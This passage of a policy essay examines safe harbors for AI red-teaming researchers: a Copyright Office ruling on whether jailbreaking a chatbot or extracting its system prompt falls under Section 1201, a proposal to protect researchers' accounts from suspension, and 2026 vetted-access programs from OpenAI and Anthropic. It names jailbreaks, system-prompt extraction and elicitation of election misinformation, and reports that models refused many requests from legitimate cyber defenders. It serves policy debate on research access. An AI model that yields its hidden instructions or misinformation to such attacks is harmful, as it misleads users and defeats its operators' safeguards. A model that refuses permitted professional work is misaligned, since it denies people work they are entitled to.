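Perlmutter also looked for research that Section 1201 had stopped, and found none. Supporters had cited a study of chatbot attacks that left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. She accepted this as some evidence that suspensions hurt research, but the researchers had not said that a law deterred them. She noted that Southen had opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him, and had finished his project. Nobody had shown that Midjourney threatened him with a Section 1201 claim. Many other studies had tested commercial chatbots without reported trouble.

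The supporters had also cited the safe harbor paper as evidence of a chilling effect, but the U.S. Copyright Office found its examples inadequate. The exemption that security researchers had once needed was for different research, and OpenAI's hacking allegation was vague and had no clear link to Section 1201. The paper's remaining example was Weiss's petition itself, which the supporters were citing the paper to defend. Perlmutter replied that filing a petition cannot be evidence of harm.

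Her standard was demanding. Without a lawsuit or a threatening letter, she wanted an "objective basis" for the fear or an example of abandoned work. Abandoned work leaves little record, and researchers who keep quiet to avoid trouble are unlikely to describe it in a federal proceeding. Still, the supporters included people who do this research for a living, and one anonymous account of a specific project dropped because of Section 1201 would have made their case much stronger.

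The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, reached the opposite conclusion. It agreed that new accounts and request limits fall outside Section 1201, but disagreed about using jailbreak prompts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to a conversation. The NTIA argued that if the company trained the model to keep those instructions secret, extracting them bypasses a digital lock.

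The agency also gave more weight to the fears the academics described. It responded well to the point about terms of service, arguing that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201, so the statute can deter people whom the contract alone would not.

As a fallback, the NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing exemption for security research as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that. The existing exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner or operator, which an uninvited tester of an online chatbot doesn't have. The supporters had copied this condition into their proposal, where it would have excluded most of the people they wanted to help. The NTIA suggested dropping it, but Perlmutter had strong reservations about authorizing people to use servers they had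 no legal right to access, since the owners would bear the risk of abuse and the cost of running the models.

### What the refusal does to the argument

The refusal to grant an exemption weakens the paper's claim that Section 1201 threatens researchers. If Perlmutter is right, the promise not to sue under Section 1201 protects them from a suit that would probably fail. She also saw this as a reason to refuse the exemption, since granting it might suggest that similar work without an exemption was illegal.

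But the refusal strengthens the paper's main claim, that companies' terms of service and their enforcement restrict research. The Register concluded this in almost the same words, and the rights holders had argued it to defeat the exemption. So the waiver of conflicting terms matters more than the copyright promise, and a promise not to sue would not be enough, because a company can still close a researcher's account.

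The finding leaves some legal risk in place. Perlmutter had limited evidence, a court could disagree with her as the NTIA did, and she did not rule on whether red teaming violates the CFAA. The February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI still listed legal action among the threats. A researcher without a lawyer may also fear a weak claim almost as much as a strong one, because defending against either is expensive. Companies therefore still have a reason to promise not to sue. A developer gives up very little by waiving a claim it would probably lose, and the promise spares researchers from having to work out whether Perlmutter was right.

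Supporters of an exemption had until August 2026 to petition the U.S. Copyright Office again for its next round. In October, the office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That overview does not mention AI research, so it is unclear whether anyone petitioned again. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should survive with its conditions intact. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

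## The technical safe harbor: protecting researchers' accounts

A company that promises not to sue can still quickly end a research project by closing the researcher's account, without a court or anyone else outside the company considering whether the researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues therefore drafted a second commitment, in which the company makes "all reasonable efforts to not penalize" accounts used for good-faith research, provided the researchers follow its disclosure policy. In their launch post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they mentioned caps on the number of requests as a similar obstacle.

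Under the commitment, the company will not limit research on the grounds that it may go against the company's interests. It will run a research access program that gives proposals independent, transparent and timely review. If it restricts an account for alleged misuse, it will offer a transparent appeal. If it finds that it has penalized good-faith research, it will reinstate the account.

This commitment is softer than the legal safe harbor, in which the company says it will not sue. A company decides whether to sue, but its automated systems constantly flag accounts and get some of them wrong, so it could not keep an absolute promise to protect accounts for long. The softer wording means a researcher would struggle to show that a company's efforts were unreasonable. Reinstatement also covers only the account, so it would not have refunded the money that Southen lost.

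### Who vouches for a researcher

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" admits that the hard part is distinguishing researchers from attackers without burdening the company. It suggests bringing in outsiders, either before the research starts or after an account is suspended.

In the version with advance review, companies let universities, government bodies or civil society groups decide who gets access. Each organization authorizes its own researchers and has its own API keys, codes that identify whose software is sending prompts. The company can trace any misuse to a key, and the organization is responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues suggest a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program through which AI developers were already giving researchers credits. NAIRR would also help choose the partner organizations, since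 a company choosing alone might pick a few friendly universities and exclude its critics. The authors wanted the partners to include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

The paper's precedent is research on Meta's social media data, which shows that a large company will let a university, in this case the University of Michigan, act as a trusted intermediary between itself and researchers. Unlike a dataset, a chatbot produces new text for each user on the company's own machines, and the company can cut off a university's key whenever it likes. The authors accept this, and write that developers would not have to "fully relinquish access control".

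Companies that won't share the decision at all could have it reviewed afterwards. They would publish their criteria and outcomes, answer applicants within a fixed time, give reasons, and let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The research community could then see whether a company kept rejecting a certain kind of applicant, and complain. This is easier for the company, but it only works if the company cares about complaints.

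### A worked example

In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues combine the two approaches into one procedure. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot produces election misinformation more readily in Hausa than in English. In March the team fills out the company's registration form, giving its members' names, proof of their affiliations, the API key, the research focus, the forbidden topics it will raise, and a timeline of April to June.

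In May the company's filter flags the account for hundreds of prompts that break the usage policy. The company looks up the key and finds a registration. Without one, it could suspend the account at once. Instead, it checks whether the team belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fit the registered topics and dates, and whether the team has broken the disclosure policy, for instance by publishing a flaw without warning. Researchers report flaws through the same platform, so the disclosure record is easy to find.

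Everything matches, except that the team has also asked for threats against poll workers, which the form doesn't mention. The company suspends the account. The team appeals, explaining that threats were the natural next step once the false claims had got through. Ideally an independent reviewer hears the appeal and applies written criteria. The company can also ask the head of department whether the university stands behind the work. The authors suggest a time limit of about 30 days. (Even a team that passes every check can lose its account if the company still has concerns, but the company then contacts the supervisor and gives its reasons.)

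For this team the procedure works fairly well. The company has an easy way to learn that an alarming account is probably harmless, and someone to phone if it isn't sure. The delay is a bigger problem, because 30 days is a third of the project. In his October 2024 talk, Longpre noted that models and their safeguards change frequently after release. A team that wins its appeal may come back to a different chatbot and have to start the comparison again.

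The company also learns from registration which account is testing its model, on what topics and when. A company that wanted a flattering result could improve the model's answers on those topics before the tests, or have the model answer that account more carefully. The researchers could check for this by repeating some prompts from an ordinary account, but the safe harbor would not protect that account.

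### The tester without an institution

A Hausa-speaking translator who works alone might instead take on the project after noticing the false answers while using the chatbot at home. She had no research plan until then, so she hasn't registered, and the company can suspend her account immediately. If she registers before going further, the form asks for an institutional affiliation, with an email address and a website as evidence, which she can't provide. Even if she sticks to her plan and reports every flaw on time, she fails the affiliation check. She might appeal, but she has no supervisor or head of department to explain the work and vouch for it.

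Longpre and colleagues did try to include more researchers. Their list of acceptable institutions would include major universities as well as organizations like EleutherAI and Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on African languages. Masakhane might sponsor the translator, but she would need its goodwill, and a volunteer group has good reason to hesitate over a stranger whose project is to get a chatbot to produce falsehoods.

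This is hard to reconcile with the legal safe harbor, which protects researchers based only on their conduct. Account protection also depends on who the researchers are, and Southen would probably not have qualified. The authors offer the procedure as a sketch, and a company could fix it by treating affiliation as one kind of evidence among several. A record of responsibly reported flaws is arguably better evidence of good faith than a university email address.

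### Attackers who pose as researchers

If companies exempt researchers' accounts from suspension, attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would not enable more misuse, because people lose its protection if they are later found to have broken the law or the disclosure policy. Brundage and colleagues, who want safe harbors to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, likewise say that researchers must show they met the conditions, and that any dispute about this can be settled afterwards.

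That is a good answer for lawsuits, where a court can spend a year reading everyone's emails. An account filter has to act on a handful of prompts, when a researcher and an attacker may have typed the same thing. If the model has already provided working attack code, closing the account later doesn't take the code back. Longpre called the researchers' duties "verifiable" in his talk, and some are. A company can check whether someone reported a flaw before publishing it, but it can't tell from its logs what someone did with an answer.

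The paper's point that bad actors ignore the rules anyway also serves as a reply. Klyman and colleagues put the case more strongly in their memo to Congress: "Safety testing does not entail additional safety risks." They wrote that foreign adversaries will find the flaws regardless, and that without testing nobody else will know they exist.

That goes too far, because closing an account stops even attackers who ignore the terms of service from using it. They lose time and money with each ban, so an exemption that kept them online for another month would be worth lying for. The expense of a few accounts would matter to a small-time fraudster, though it might not matter to a foreign intelligence service.

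The damage a fake researcher could do would be limited, though, because the draft's four promises protect accounts and don't require a company to loosen its model's safeguards. A fake researcher would get the same refusals as everyone else and gain only more attempts to get past them. Those extra attempts would help an attacker, but much less than a model that had stopped refusing.

The best reply is to have institutions vouch for their researchers. This deals with the timing problem, since the company knows the researcher's name and employer before it has to decide anything. Longpre and colleagues expect that checking with a researcher's department "would likely rule out the vast majority of malicious actors", which seems right except for those using a stolen key.

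But somebody has to bear the risk, and it could be large. Under OpenAI's terms for organizations in its vetted cybersecurity program, for example, if anyone uses an organization's credentials in breach of the terms, the organization must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A university lawyer who read a clause like that would want to know exactly which prompts the graduate students planned to enter. Vouching also doesn't help the translator, and a company that relies on it more to keep attackers out will let in fewer independent testers.

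### What the authors concede

Longpre and colleagues list several unsolved problems in another appendix. Companies will want to protect their trade secrets and sensitive data. Disclosure policies often restrict publishing such material, but the more outsiders have access, the harder it is to make sure they all comply.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also says that the definition of good faith may have to change as models create new risks. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the uncertainty the proposal was meant to remove, because researchers may lose their protection from one year to the next.

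Other countries' rules may differ substantially from the US law the draft is based on. Companies might also vary their policies and enforcement by region, so a team in Nigeria and a team in Boston could be treated differently for sending the same prompts.

Finally, Longpre and colleagues write that the work would benefit from "a more robust engagement with counterarguments" and that the trade-offs deserve more empirical study. That admission fits awkwardly with the abstract, where they say that companies' norms and incentives could serve the public better "without exacerbating model misuse", a phrase they kept in the ICML version's abstract. Companies hold much of the evidence that would settle the question, such as how many banned users said they were researchers and how many of those really were.

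### Vetted access in 2026

AI companies have since built their own vetting systems, but to give professionals access to less restricted models rather than to protect researchers' accounts. Their strongest models are now good enough at hacking and biology that the companies block many requests in those fields, including from professionals with a legitimate need. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many cyber defenders had been running into high refusal rates by August, when OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model called GPT-5.6-Cyber.

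Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for applicants vetted through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the cybersecurity program's three tiers. Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming reported flaws. They need government-issued photo identification. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and applicants must document their expertise, for example with professional accreditations. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US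 government.

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, if they have a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. Blue reduces refusals on some models but not on the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on those models require Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's rules for biology are stricter. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to show an organizational affiliation and the authority to apply on the organization's behalf, which seems to rule out anyone working alone.

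| | Procedure sketched by Longpre and colleagues | Anthropic's cybersecurity program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, ideally with an independent reviewer on appeal | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Someone with no institution | Fails the affiliation check | Lowest tier only | Lower tier only |
| What approval changes | The account stays open | Fewer refusals on security work | Fewer refusals on security work |
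| After a refusal or suspension | Appeal, decided in about 30 days | New application after seven days | Another attempt in some cases |

Neither company describes an independent appeal against a refusal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues objected to the phrase "sole discretion" in 2024. Anthropic does hear some appeals, since its *Identity verification* lists reviewing an appeal as a reason to look up a person's records. But in a separate program that gives scientists free credits, Anthropic calls its selection decisions "final and binding".

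OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI revoked the affected individual accounts' access. It apologized and told those users to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI would not verify them for private research unconnected with their job, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. A support agent replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher suspected a software bug. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how little an applicant can do about a mistake when nobody has the power to correct it.

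These programs support Longpre and colleagues' view that sorting researchers from attackers is manageable. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, although its Red Team reviews are running past their two-week target. A company that can run these reviews would have trouble arguing that it can't handle a registration form for safety researchers. It could also use lighter checks for them, because approval for Mythos 5.2 gives someone a model that is more willing to help with an attack, whereas a technical safe harbor only keeps an account open.

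The companies have been slower to delegate the decision. The closest to the delegated design is a plan for academic scientists described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic verifies the head of a lab, who can then add the lab's researchers. But the plan is for using Claude in research and doesn't give scientists permission to test Claude itself. Others are still pressing for independent selection. The organization that published the memo by Klyman and colleagues published two more in autumn 2026, one calling for published criteria for choosing trusted partners and the other for a clearinghouse to assign auditors neutrally.

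The larger gap is in what approved users may do. Both cybersecurity programs are for people who use a model to examine another system. OpenAI limits them to systems they own or have permission to test, and reminds them in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its usage policies still apply. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards and keeps its usage policy in force. The translator could apply to Anthropic for help analyzing malware, but neither program would protect her account if she asked a chatbot for lies about an election.
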